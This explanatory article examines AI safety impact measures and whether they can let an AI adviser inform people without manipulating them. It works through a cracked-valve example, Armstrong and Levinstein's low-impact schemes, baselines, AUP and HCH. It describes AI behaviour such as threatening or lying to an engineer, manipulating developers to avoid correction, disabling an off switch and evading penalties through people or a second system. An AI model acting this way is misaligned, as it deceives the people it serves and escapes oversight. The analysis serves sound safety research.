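# Measuring an AI's influence on people so that only the information it conveys is allowed

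## Why is it hard to let an AI inform people without letting it manipulate them?

Impact measures are formulas that AI safety researchers write to quantify how much an AI system changes the world, so that designers can keep the change small. People are part of the world, and a system that talks to people changes them, which is usually its purpose. The narrower problem here is whether a formula can let an AI change a person by informing them while counting every other kind of influence against the AI.

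Much of that other influence is called manipulation, meaning influence that goes beyond informing someone in a way people find objectionable. There is no settled account of where it begins. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines a patient's consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, but there is far less agreement about how to tell whether a given influence is manipulative. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) found that definitions made for machines tended to be too vague to implement or hard to apply across domains. One alternative with some appeal is to leave manipulation undefined, state precisely what informing a person means, and treat any other influence as suspect.

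### The cracked valve

In an invented example, an AI adviser watches the sensor readings at a chemical plant, and they show that a valve is cracked, which the engineer on shift has not noticed. The chance that the engineer shuts the line down within the hour is 10% if the adviser sends nothing and 89% if it sends the message "the valve is cracked".

Almost anyone would want the adviser to send that message. But it changes the engineer's behaviour a great deal, which an impact measure is meant to discourage. A rule against influencing the engineer therefore penalises the honest report, and the adviser complies best by keeping quiet.

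Exempting speech from the rule would not solve the problem, because an adviser that can't act physically does nearly all its work, including any harm, through words. It could falsely tell the engineer that gas is already leaking into the control room, or threaten to report the engineer to the plant manager. Exempting only true statements would stop the lie about the gas but still allow "the last person who ignored a warning on this line lost their job", which may be true but has nothing to do with the valve.

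Stating the dilemma exactly requires four terms. An *action* is something an agent can do at a given moment, such as sending a particular message. An agent's *policy* is what it would do, or with what probability, in each situation that might come up. People have policies too. The *null action* is doing nothing, which here means sending no message. A *baseline* is the state of affairs from which one measures change. In the valve case, the natural baseline is the plant as it would carry on if the adviser took the null action. This differs from the plant as it is now, since in the next hour the crack may widen or someone may spot a drip.

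Probabilities in this setting are conditional on an action. Writing the condition after a vertical bar, which reads as "given", the two figures for the engineer are:

P(shut down | report) = 0.89

P(shut down | null action) = 0.10

The figures for sending the message and for the null action (sending nothing) must be based on the same information. The adviser's readings show a cracked valve whether or not it sends a message. In most hours when it sends nothing, no valve is cracked, so using an average of those hours for the null action would mix the effect of the message with the effect of the crack.

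### Putting a number on the difference

A common measure of the difference between two probability distributions is the *total variation distance*, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. The probability of a shutdown rises from 0.10 to 0.89, and the probability of no shutdown falls from 0.90 to 0.11. Both gaps are 0.79, so the distance is 0.79 on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no outcome in common).

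With more than two outcomes, the largest gap may be for a combination of them. Suppose the engineer can shut the line down, send someone to look, or carry on, with probabilities 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70 under the null action and 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 after a report. The probability that the engineer either shuts the line down or sends someone rises from 0.30 to 0.90. This is the largest gap, so the distance is 0.60. Half the sum of the absolute differences for the separate outcomes, (0.50 + 0.10 + 0.60) / 2, is also 0.60.

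Suppose a coin toss decides whether the adviser sends its report, and an observer who sees only what the engineer did has to guess how the coin fell. A random guess is right half the time. The best possible guesser is right with probability (1 + distance) / 2, which is 0.895 in the yes/no case. A large distance means that the adviser's choice clearly affected what the engineer did.

The distance doesn't measure whether the influence is good. An adviser that talked a worried engineer out of a needed shutdown, lowering the probability of a shutdown from 0.89 to 0.10, would get the same distance of 0.79 as the honest report.

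### Why no weight on the penalty helps

Impact measures usually enter an AI's instructions as a penalty. The AI has an objective, some quantity it is meant to make large, and the designer subtracts a term that grows with impact:

score(action) = objective(action) − weight × impact(action)

The weight sets how much of the objective the AI should give up to avoid one unit of impact. Designers raise it if they find that the AI interferes too much and lower it if they find the AI useless. They might hope that some setting in between makes the adviser send its honest report without the threats.

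The valve case has no such setting. Suppose a shutdown is worth 10 points to the objective and anything else is worth 0, and impact is the total variation distance between what the engineer does after the adviser's action and what the engineer does after the null action. Suppose the adviser can also send the report with a threat to the engineer's job, which raises the probability of a shutdown to 0.99.

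| Adviser's action | Probability of shutdown | Impact | Score at weight 5 | Score at weight 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null action | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Honest report | 0.89 | 0.79 | 4.95 | −2.95 |
| Report with threat | 0.99 | 0.89 | 5.45 | −3.45 |

The threat scores highest at a weight of 5 and silence scores highest at 15, but no weight makes the honest report the sole best option. If p is the probability of a shutdown, and p is at least 0.10, the score is 10p − weight × (p − 0.10), which is a straight line in p with slope 10 − weight. The honest report's p lies between those of silence and the threat. When the weight is below 10, the score rises with p and the adviser does best with whatever pushes the engineer hardest, while above 10 the score falls with p and the adviser does best by saying nothing. At exactly 10, all three options tie.

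If the penalty rises faster than the distance itself, the adviser's best option can be one that moves the engineer a moderate amount. For example, if the designer squares the distance and sets the weight at about 6.3, the best option is the honest report, which moves the engineer by 0.79. But a lie about gas in the control room that also moved the engineer by 0.79 would score just as well. The penalty selects only an amount of influence, so it can't distinguish the report from the lie, which differ in how they influence the engineer.

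Exempting speech also fails in the same table, for a simpler reason. If every message's impact is set to zero, the score is 10p, and the threat has the highest score, 9.9.

The arithmetic does depend on the example, in which shutdown is the right response and the threat pushes the engineer toward it, as the truth does. If the objective rewarded the accuracy of the engineer's beliefs, the threat would have no advantage over the plain report. But the report would still incur the full penalty for being useful, and if the penalty's weight were high enough, the AI would again do best by saying nothing.

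### Actions, or dispositions

The problem may be what the impact term compares. The simplest way to measure influence on a person is to predict what they will do if the AI acts and what they will do if it does not, then take the distance between the two predictions. The calculation above did this with the engineer's expected actions over the next hour.

This measure is also easy to evade. Suppose the adviser's messages over several weeks lead the engineer to trust it more than the gauges. Nothing unusual happens in those weeks, so the engineer does what they would have done anyway, and the measured influence is close to zero. The change shows only when a gauge and the adviser disagree, or when a manager asks whether to switch the adviser off.

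A more robust measure compares the engineer's policy after the adviser's action with the policy after the null action. The policy describes how the engineer would behave in each of a wide range of plausible situations, rather than only in the coming hour. Nobody knows another person's policy for certain, so strictly the comparison is between two probability distributions over policies. If the situations include the contradictory gauge and the manager's question, the measure now detects the weeks of misplaced trust.

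Unfortunately, measuring influence across many situations also gives more weight to an honest report of a cracked valve. An engineer who knows about the crack shuts down the line today, and would also order a part tomorrow, refuse to route extra flow through that section, and warn the night shift. Facts are useful because they bear on many situations, and the measure counts each of those uses as influence. In a made-up example, impact is how far the engineer's behavior shifts, averaged over ten situations. The honest report shifts it by 0.79 in the four situations that involve the valve and by nothing in the other six, for an average of about 0.32. Flattery that leaves the engineer slightly too ready to defer to the adviser shifts it by 0.20 in all ten, for an average of 0.20, so the honest report counts as the greater influence.

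The only statements that pass freely are those that would make no difference to anything the person might do, and an adviser limited to them would be of little use. Measuring changes in policies instead of actions detects lasting influence better, but it still doesn't separate information from other kinds of influence, because the baseline in both cases is an engineer who has not heard about the valve.

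### Where the central proposal came from

That suggests changing the baseline to how the engineer would be if the adviser did nothing and the engineer heard only the statement "the valve is cracked". If the engineer after the adviser's action hardly differs from this baseline, the action has had little effect beyond that of the statement. The plain report passes this test easily. The threat should fail, because it frightens the engineer and the statement alone does not.

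The best-known attempt to write this down is a short forum post, "HCH as a measure of manipulation", dated 11 March 2017. Orthonormal, the pseudonymous poster, called it a "half-baked idea" from a conversation with Jessica, Ryan and Tsvi. The post sets aside measures based on actions and on policies because they would have the AI hide from people to avoid influencing them. Instead of the engineer's actions, it compares the answers of an idealised version of the engineer, known as HCH. *Humans Consulting HCH* describes this as a human answering questions with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates what that same human would answer, where the imitated human has such a machine too.

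The post is now on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk. It very probably first appeared on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a smaller venue for technical work on alignment that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, opened to the public with *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015). A new forum tied to LessWrong replaced it and took over all its content (Habryka, 2018, *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*). The post's author, orthonormal, mentions having worked at MIRI and later leaving (*All of orthonormal's Comments + Replies*).

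The proposal was chiefly meant to protect the AI's own developers, which isn't clear from the valve example. This focus reflects the concerns of the forum where it was posted. *Welcome New Contributors*, a notice to the forum's new users, lists among its topics the danger that a machine given the wrong goals may look for ways to avoid being corrected. Talking its developers out of the correction would be one such way. Orthonormal wanted a definition of manipulation simple enough to go into an instruction ("do not manipulate your developers") or into an impact penalty that treats manipulation as an especially serious kind of impact. The post ends by asking whether the approach obviously fails, could obviously be improved, or reduces to something simpler.

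## What do impact penalties compare, and how can they exempt a message?

Orthonormal's proposal adds a statement to the world in which the AI does nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) had taken a similar approach on a larger scale two years earlier, in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They compared the whole world with a working AI to the whole world without one, and looked for a way to exclude the AI's message from the comparison.

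Their concern was that simple goals become dangerous when a system is very powerful. Such a system could filter spam by shutting down the internet, or cure a person's cancer by killing the person. Designers could list the methods they forbid, but the list would have to grow with the AI's power. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted an AI that pursues its goal while changing the world very little, whatever the goal is:

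U = u − μR

This is the penalised score from the valve table, where u is the objective, R is the impact and μ (mu) is the weight. The designer caps u at a level the AI can easily get close to, so that extra success can't offset a large penalty.

The baseline is the world in which the AI never turned on. To make this a real possibility, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through and the AI turns on, and ¬X ("not X") is the event that it doesn't. X is almost certain because the designers want to use their AI, but one can still ask how likely a flood is given ¬X.

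The AI also sits in a sealed box so that people outside can't see whether it is running, since that knowledge alone would make the two worlds differ. Armstrong and Levinstein mention a remaining difficulty in a footnote. If the signal failed, the builders would probably try again, and the world without the AI would soon have one.

### Three ways to measure the difference

Everything an AI does changes the world physically, and the differences grow with time. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Nobody could have predicted this large consequence from the breakfast, so Armstrong and Levinstein don't want the penalty to count it. They therefore compare forecasts, made in advance,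 of the world with and without the AI, rather than what actually happens in each.

To leave out the atoms, they describe each world by a long list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds with the same values on the whole list count as the same. This is *coarse-graining*. If V is one complete set of values, the penalty is

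R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

which is the largest change that the AI's coming on makes to the probability of any one set of values. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI works from its own estimates. The protection is meant to come from their number. With billions of them, an AI should be unable to gain much power without disturbing some. The list can't include anything tied too closely to the switch, such as the AI's own electricity use, although the whole county's use might be acceptable.

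Taken literally, the formula can assign almost no penalty to a catastrophe, because R measures the change in probability of one set of values at a time, while total variation distance also accounts for combinations of them. Suppose the world without the AI is equally likely to end up in any of a million sets of values, and an AI that seized control would make it equally likely to end up in any of a different million. The two distributions don't overlap, so the total variation distance is 1. But no single set of values changes in probability by more than one in a million, so R is 0.000001. With billions of variables, there are far more than a million possible sets of values, so R could be even smaller. Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work, and using the total variation distance itself would avoid the problem. Either version of R is at most 1, so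 the penalty for a catastrophe is at most μ, and the designer must cap u below that.

Counting changes also doesn't measure how much each one matters. In their review *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) give a more ordinary example in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. An AI that runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of its waste would choose a small amount of toxic waste over a larger amount of harmless waste.

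Armstrong and Levinstein's measure of *importance* comes closer to what people care about. It takes a large set of utility functions, chosen to include roughly everything humans might value, and checks how much each one's expected value depends on whether the AI came on:

R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

E is the expected value, u′ is one of the utility functions, and S is a set of other facts about the world. If the AI has little impact, knowing whether it was turned on should make little difference to any of these expectations, whatever else one knows. The drawback is that somebody, or some AI, has to choose the utility functions.

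Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest measuring whether anyone could later detect the AI. Someone who lived in 19th-century London probably had little impact if no trace of them remains. The formal version imagines an observer with unlimited reasoning power who receives random pieces of evidence from the world as it is, say, 50 years later. The measure is the share of all the evidence that the observer needs before the evidence received is about ten times as probable on one hypothesis as on the other. An AI that had rebuilt the world would be detectable after a few pieces. Armstrong and Levinstein use this share as the penalty R, but that gives the smallest penalty to the AI that is easiest to detect. Subtracting the share from 1 would fix this.

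None of these measures leaves much room for advice. A coherent message from the box is strong evidence that the AI is on, and whatever people do about the message is a further difference between the worlds. One remedy is to start with a penalty weight so high that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI becomes useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million steps might change nothing and the next might lead straight to dangerous behaviour. In the valve table, the jump comes at a weight of 10.

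### Putting the message on both sides

Their alternative is to allow the wanted effect explicitly. If O is the message that comes out of the box, they add it to both sides of the comparison:

R = max |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|

The right-hand side makes sense only if O could appear without the AI, so a backup device sends a random message whenever the AI is off. The device will hardly ever produce a sensible sentence, but any chance above zero of producing O is enough. The penalty now depends on whether it makes any difference that the AI, rather than the device, wrote this exact message.

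Suppose the adviser from the cracked-valve example is in the box and both sides of the comparison include the sensor readings. Let V have only two parts: whether the engineer shuts the line down, and whether the pressure alarm on the next line is working. The alarm keeps working unless someone disables it. Gibberish from the backup device does not affect the engineer, but the sentence "the valve is cracked" leads to a shutdown with probability 0.89, whichever source it comes from.

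| What the adviser does | Probability of shutdown | R without the exemption | R with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the honest report | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Sends the honest report and disables the alarm over the network | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Lies that gas is leaking into the control room | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Sends the report with a threat to the engineer's job | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0 |

The honest report now incurs no penalty, but disabling the alarm still incurs a large one. If the report had come from the backup device, there would be a 0.89 probability that the line was shut and the alarm working, whereas the adviser's tampering makes that outcome impossible. So the exemption separates the message from the AI's other actions.

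It does not separate honest messages from dishonest ones. The lie and the threat also score zero, because the same words would have frightened the engineer just as much if chance had produced them. The adviser could also get the alarm disabled without using the network, by persuading the engineer to do it, and R would again be zero. Armstrong and Levinstein call the arrangement an "unsafe output channel" and say that it confines the risk to the message, which can still be very dangerous.

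The honest report gets a penalty of zero only if both sides of the comparison include the sensor readings. Suppose the comparison leaves them out, a valve cracks in one hour in a hundred, and the adviser reports only real cracks. If V includes whether the maintenance crew finds a crack, the crew is certain to find one when the adviser sent the message, but finds one only 1% of the time when the backup device sent it. R is then 0.99, so the adviser is penalized for an accurate report. Armstrong and Levinstein's detectability measure includes background information, but only what was known before the AI was turned on, so the readings would have to be added.

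### Waiting for the announcement

A variant of the exemption deals with some of this. Armstrong and Levinstein start by replacing the random device with something that can write sensibly, such as a person or a chatbot, so that a coherent message no longer shows that the AI is on. Left at that, the AI would do best by imitating the person or chatbot perfectly. To get more out of it, the designers promise to announce later whether the advice was good. The penalty then compares worlds in which they made the announcement, A, and no longer holds the wording of the message fixed:

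R = max |P(V | X, A) − P(V | ¬X, A)|

Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of a tip on one of a thousand stocks. If the AI is off, the box names a stock at random, and A is the announcement that the stock it named outperformed all the others. By luck, A has a probability of 0.001. An AI that picked the winner half the time would raise this to 0.5 without being penalized, because the formula covers only worlds in which A happened. They call the AI a "probability pump" because it makes more likely something that could have happened anyway.

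This version can penalize the message itself. Suppose the plant's backup device picks at random from a list of plain fault reports, the crew checks every valve at the end of the shift, and A is the crew's confirmation of the reported fault. If the adviser is off and A happens, the engineer must have received the plain report about the valve, and shuts the line down with probability 0.89. The adviser's plain report gives the same probability, so R is 0. Adding a threat raises the probability to 0.99, so R is 0.10.

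With 10 points for a shutdown, the honest report scores 8.9 at any weight μ, the threat scores 9.9 − 0.10μ, and silence scores at most 1. The small penalty on the threat is therefore enough to make the honest report score highest at every weight above 10. No weight could do that in the valve table, because the baseline there was an engineer who had heard nothing.

The improvement requires a list of acceptable messages, a reasonable chance of success without the AI, and a way to confirm success that the AI can't influence. The last requirement matters because an announcement is only loosely tied to the outcome people want. Armstrong and Levinstein say it would be very dangerous to give the AI the announcement as a goal. Orthonormal's test also compares the AI's action with a plain statement, but doesn't require events to confirm it.

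In another of their schemes, the penalty always covers the content of messages. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, work out where to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice supplies one coordinate and Bob the other, and each calculates its impact as if the other AI were off. One coordinate isn't enough to aim the laser, so each message counts as low impact, but the two together save the planet. The scheme fails if the AIs can observe each other. It also only suits tasks that split into parts that are useless separately, and a warning about a valve probably can't be split that way.

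### Which world counts as doing nothing?

Armstrong and Levinstein's AI makes a single comparison, between a world where it was turned on and one where it wasn't. An adviser that acts repeatedly needs a baseline that is updated as events unfold. Several baselines are possible, and each creates different incentives. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) built small grid-based games to show these incentives.

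The simplest baseline is the state of the world at the start. In one game, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who will eat it. The program gets a reward for reaching a goal square and can get there equally fast with or without taking the sushi off the belt. Penalties that measured change from the starting state led it to take the sushi, because the person eating it would count as a change. Applied to people's beliefs, the same baseline would reward an AI for stopping them from learning anything, even from each other.

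Comparing with a world in which the AI has done nothing since the start removes that incentive, since the person eats the sushi in that world too. This is nearly the same as Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, except that the AI is present but idle, and Lindner and colleagues point out that its presence alone can affect its surroundings. But the do-nothing baseline can also give the AI a reason to undo something useful it has done. In a second game, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the program earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the do-nothing world, so it counts as impact as long as it stays intact. Under several of the penalties, the program took the vase off, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt. This is called *offsetting*. An adviser that had earned its points for a shutdown would have the same reason to talk the engineer into restarting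 the line.

The *stepwise* baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything so far. The program receives one penalty for moving the vase and gains nothing by moving it back. To catch delayed effects, the program also has to simulate what would follow from each choice if it then did nothing, which is called an *inaction rollout*. All the penalties that used this baseline performed well in the vase game.

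However, people sometimes want offsetting. A robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again. Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, gives the example of a car that must accelerate to reach its destination, with a red light and a pedestrian further along the road. Once the car is moving, doing nothing means running the light and hitting the pedestrian. The stepwise penalty applies when the car accelerates, but not when it then lets the collision happen. A penalty measured from the start of the journey would still count the collision, which would give the car a reason to brake.

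These examples also show that doing nothing isn't always safe. If an AI is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that the AI would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway. Doing nothing seems safer for an adviser that only sends messages, but not if the engineer has come to rely on its warnings and reads silence as good news.

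There are two ways to work out the probabilities for any baseline. One is to condition on the AI's having done nothing, which means asking what one would expect on learning that. The other is to suppose that something made the AI do nothing and left everything before that moment unchanged, which is a causal intervention. Armstrong and Levinstein condition for simplicity and mention the causal reading in a footnote. In their set-up the two should agree, because whether the AI comes on depends on chance in the gas, so an observer who learns X learns nothing about anything earlier.

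Conditioning on the adviser's silence and intervening to make it silent can give different results when the measure compares single actions, as it does in Naiff and Goel's restatement of these measures. The adviser is mostly silent when the valve is sound, so conditioning on silence alone mixes the effect of the report with the effect of the crack. An intervention keeps the crack in both cases being compared. Conditioning on the readings as well as the silence also does this, provided that nothing else influenced the adviser's choice.

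### When an effect passes through a person

Suppose the pressure alarm sometimes interrupts production, and the adviser would score better with the alarm off. The adviser tells the engineer that the alarm is faulty, and the engineer disables it. A penalty has to count the loss of the alarm either as the adviser's impact or as the engineer's own doing.

If an impact penalty compares how an engineer acts with how the engineer would have acted without hearing from an AI adviser, then everything people do in response to the adviser counts as the adviser's impact. An engineer who gets an honest report about one valve might freely decide to replace every valve in the plant, and the adviser would be penalized for every replacement. An AI in this position has an incentive to stop people from reacting at all. Researchers describe such an AI as *clingy* because it limits other people's effects on the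 world as well as its own.

The penalty can leave people's choices to them by holding their reactions fixed. It compares the world in which the AI acts and people respond with an imaginary one in which the AI does nothing but people respond as if it had acted. The engineer replaces the valves in both worlds, so the valves drop out of the comparison, but unfortunately the alarm does too. An AI with this penalty can avoid being penalized for almost anything by getting a person to do it, through persuasion, threats or more direct coercion. The exemption for O has the same weakness, but only for reactions to the message.

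Counting people's reactions makes the AI responsible for what they freely decide, while ignoring those reactions assumes that people can't be corrupted. A rule in between would have to distinguish an AI that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from an AI that does something harmless, after which someone decides to break a vase. That seems hard to do without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable, which impact measures were supposed to avoid.

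There is a reasonable case for counting the reactions, because keeping people from acting is itself a large departure from the do-nothing world. The penalty seems to discourage an AI from locking the engineer in a storeroom, and so might encourage it to avoid undue influence and otherwise leave people alone. But it doesn't discourage silence, which isn't penalized and leaves the engineer ignorant of the crack.

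With a stepwise baseline, an AI can influence someone now and benefit later without being penalized, because by then the person's new beliefs are part of what would happen anyway. Inaction rollouts count this later effect only if the AI's model predicts what the person will do. A baseline of inaction from the start keeps counting the effects of the persuasion, but it also brings back offsetting, which gives the AI an incentive to persuade the engineer to restart a line that should stay shut. Combining the two baselines might work better, but it isn't obvious how to do so.

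### Counting options instead of events

Some later penalties measure what the AI could still bring about after an action, and not what the world is like. For *relative reachability*, Krakovna and colleagues consider every possible state of the world and ask how easily the AI could reach it from the baseline and from the current state:

penalty = average over states of max(reachability from baseline − reachability from current state, 0)

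Reachability runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the AI can never reach the state. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases makes many more states unreachable. States that become easier to reach don't count toward the penalty.

Alexander Turner and colleagues generalised this as *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP. It replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals, which the AI isn't pursuing, and looks at how well the AI could achieve each of them if it tried:

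penalty = average over auxiliary goals of |value attainable from baseline − value attainable from current state|

The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses, which makes AUP better at detecting the adviser that spends weeks winning the engineer's trust. If the engineer now does whatever it suggests, the adviser can get the line shut down or kept running just by asking. Its ability to achieve either goal has increased, although nothing visible has happened, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that increase. Krakovna and colleagues found a similar difference in a game in which the program could disable its own off switch. With a baseline of inaction from the start, the program disabled the switch under penalties that counted only losses, but not under those that counted both gains and losses.

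Neither measure separates information from manipulation. An honest report that turns out to be right also makes the engineer trust the adviser more, and AUP penalises that too. Naiff and Goel explain that AUP tracks only what the AI itself could achieve, so the AI can avoid the penalty by building a second system and letting that system gain the power. This works if the second system acts independently once it exists. An engineer whom the AI has thoroughly persuaded might serve the same purpose.

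The basic design is still in use, although the grid games date from 2018 and exact relative reachability isn't practical in anything much larger. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026) describes a world in which the agent takes no action as the usual baseline in work on side effects. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise version because it avoids penalising one action several times and doesn't penalise inaction. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to AI agents and adjust the weight automatically, raising it after each failure and lowering it when things go well.

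*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) presents the recent design that deals most fully with messages. The design gives an assistant five separate scores in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having little impact and, last, doing its task. The impact score uses a version of AUP. The truth score is +1 if every sentence the assistant says is true, given the state of the world and what the assistant has observed, and −1 otherwise. Nayebi reports that existing tests of truthfulness and impact work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), but that agents working for hours will need richer data.

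Under this scheme, the lie about gas in the control room fails the truth test, though Armstrong and Levinstein's exemption would have allowed it. The remark "The last person who ignored a warning on this line lost their job" passes if it is true. The impact score might still register this remark, but only if it changes the prospects of one of the auxiliary goals the designer happened to choose.

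## What is HCH, and why use it as the reference human?

The penalties above measure events in the world or the AI's own options. Orthonormal's proposal instead compares the answers a person would give to questions after thinking them over. Nobody can observe those answers directly, so Orthonormal uses a definition from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher.

In January 2016 Christiano posted *Humans Consulting HCH*, which describes a person, Hugh, who has a machine that answers questions exactly as he would if he had the machine. In effect, Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. The last H in the acronym stands for HCH itself. Christiano thought HCH had plenty of problems but was the best precise specification available of "a human's enlightened judgment".

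### One question, several copies

*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses a multiplication to show how the copies divide the work. The paper comes from Ought, a research organisation that studied how to split thinking into small tasks. In its example, each person has 15 minutes. Suppose someone asks Hugh for 351 × 5019. He might ask the machine for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, and a separate copy of Hugh would receive each question. The first copy knows nothing about the larger problem. It might ask for 3 × 5019, get back 15,057 and add two zeros. The three copies return 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019, and Hugh adds them to get 1,761,669.

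Hugh's clock stops while the copies work. Otherwise the copies, their copies and everyone below them would have to finish within his 15 minutes.

The engineer at the chemical plant could handle the question "should we shut the line down tonight?" in the same way. One copy could estimate how long a cracked valve of this type usually holds, another what a leak would do, and a third what a shutdown would cost. The engineer at the top still has to combine those answers, which is harder than adding three numbers, or ask another copy which answer matters most.

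### How the questions run out

It isn't obvious that this process ever finishes. Richard_Kennaway, a commenter on Christiano's post, pointed out that if Hugh just hands his question to the machine, the copy will do the same, and nobody will do any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that Hugh can answer what he can and split up only what is too complicated. Someone proving a theorem might see that three lemmas would be enough to prove it and ask for a proof of each. The copy with the first lemma might need three smaller ones, and eventually a copy gets one that it can prove directly. Copies can also pass down a record of the questions above them, to detect loops where A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. A copy can always report that it couldn't find an answer.

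Ought's solution is to give Hugh a fixed budget of calls, which he divides among the sub-questions. A copy of Hugh with no calls left has to answer alone. HCH is the same process with an unlimited budget.

Kennaway also doubted that the tree gains anything, because if every question gets smaller on the way down, Hugh ends up with the answer he would have reached by himself, only faster. That may be right for a Hugh with unlimited time and patience, but the real Hugh has neither, and HCH is supposed to represent more thinking than a person can do in a lifetime.

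### When there is more than one HCH

Christiano had given a more mathematical version of the idea in an earlier essay, *Implementing our considered judgment*. Let J be a function that takes a question and returns an answer, where both are computer files of at most one gigabyte. Let R(Q, J) be the answer Hugh gives to question Q after a few days' work with J at hand. J reflects Hugh's considered judgment if

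J(Q) = R(Q, J) for every question Q

Such a J is called a *fixed point* because Hugh, when he can consult J, gives the same answers as J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one exists if J can randomize its answers, but there can be more than one.

Suppose someone asks Hugh whether a valve is safe, and he asks the machine the same question and repeats its answer. If the machine answers yes with probability p, so does Hugh, and every p from 0 to 1 is a fixed point. If Hugh instead gives the opposite answer, then p = 1 − p and the only solution is p = 0.5, which is why J has to be able to randomise. Now suppose the valve is safe, and Hugh checks it himself one time in a hundred and otherwise repeats the machine's answer. Then p = 0.01 + 0.99p and the only solution is p = 1, so in this example a small amount of independent work is enough to determine the answer.

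This problem doesn't arise when each question leads only to smaller ones. To find out whether White wins a game of chess, Hugh can go through White's possible moves and ask about each resulting position. He recognises checkmate without help, so his answers about finished games don't depend on the machine, and those answers determine all the others. He has to watch for games that loop back to an earlier position. Christiano calls sets of questions that eventually run out *well-founded*.

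Without that property, some of the fixed points might be terrible. The commenter cousin_it suggested that HCH could return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Every copy would then return it because every copy had read it, and the definition would be satisfied. Christiano agreed that, even for a specified human, HCH isn't uniquely defined if the questions aren't well-founded. He replied that if a bad solution exists, somebody has to rule it out.

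His earlier essay raised the same worry about a "virus" rather than a universal answer. He thought the extreme case unlikely, since Hugh can answer some questions directly and probably wouldn't answer those with a virus. He considered circular questions and exhaustive searches more dangerous, because a search through every possible argument may find one that is persuasive but wrong. His remedy was to check everything. *Implementing our considered judgment* describes how Hugh can ask before each step whether it might introduce an error, repeat comparisons in different ways, and ask whether looking at an answer might lead him to make a mistake. This works only if the checks remove errors faster than they add them.

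If the tree's depth is limited, the people in it can't all be passing on an answer that nobody came up with, because those at the bottom have no machine to consult. But someone at the bottom could still write an infectious message, one that makes readers pass it on as their own answer. In a made-up example, the tree has ten levels, each person asks ten questions, and one in a million of the people at the bottom writes an infectious message. If each copy has an even chance of converting its reader, and all these chances are independent, the message becomes the final answer about 82% of the time. If each copy has only a one in ten chance, that falls to about one in a million. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because all the readers are copies of the same person, so a message that works on one will probably work on most.

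Both problems matter for measuring manipulation. Orthonormal compares a person's HCH after the AI's action with the same person's HCH after the null action. If both return the universal answer, the comparison shows no difference, whatever the AI did to the person. If HCH has several solutions, the comparison could use a different one for each case and show a large difference even when the AI did nothing wrong. A usable measure therefore needs well-founded questions or a rule for choosing a solution.

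### Three million years of thinking

HCH is a family of arrangements. Rafael Harth, another commenter, writes it with two parameters, the human h and the time t that each copy has to think. A finite version also needs a number of levels and a number of questions per person.

Cousin_it proposed one set of values to make the idea less slippery: one day per person, ten questions each and ten levels. The number of people is then

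1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000,000 = 1,111,111,111

If each person works for a day, the total is 1,111,111,111 person-days, or about three million years. Ninety per cent of the people are on the bottom level and can't ask anyone else questions. Some of the effort is wasted because no copy knows what the others are doing. Vaniver noted that copies in different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times.

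Christiano guessed that the hardest problem such a tree could solve was roughly getting from no calculus to general relativity, though he said that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. His guess assumed that the copies could use *pointers*, which are labels that let a person pass on a piece of data without reading it. Ought's example is sorting a list of a million items, which is too long to send to anyone in the tree. With pointers, each person handles a few items and passes along labels for the rest.

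Cousin_it was not convinced, because one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus, and asked what a typical day would look like for people at different levels of the tree. Christiano did not answer in the thread.

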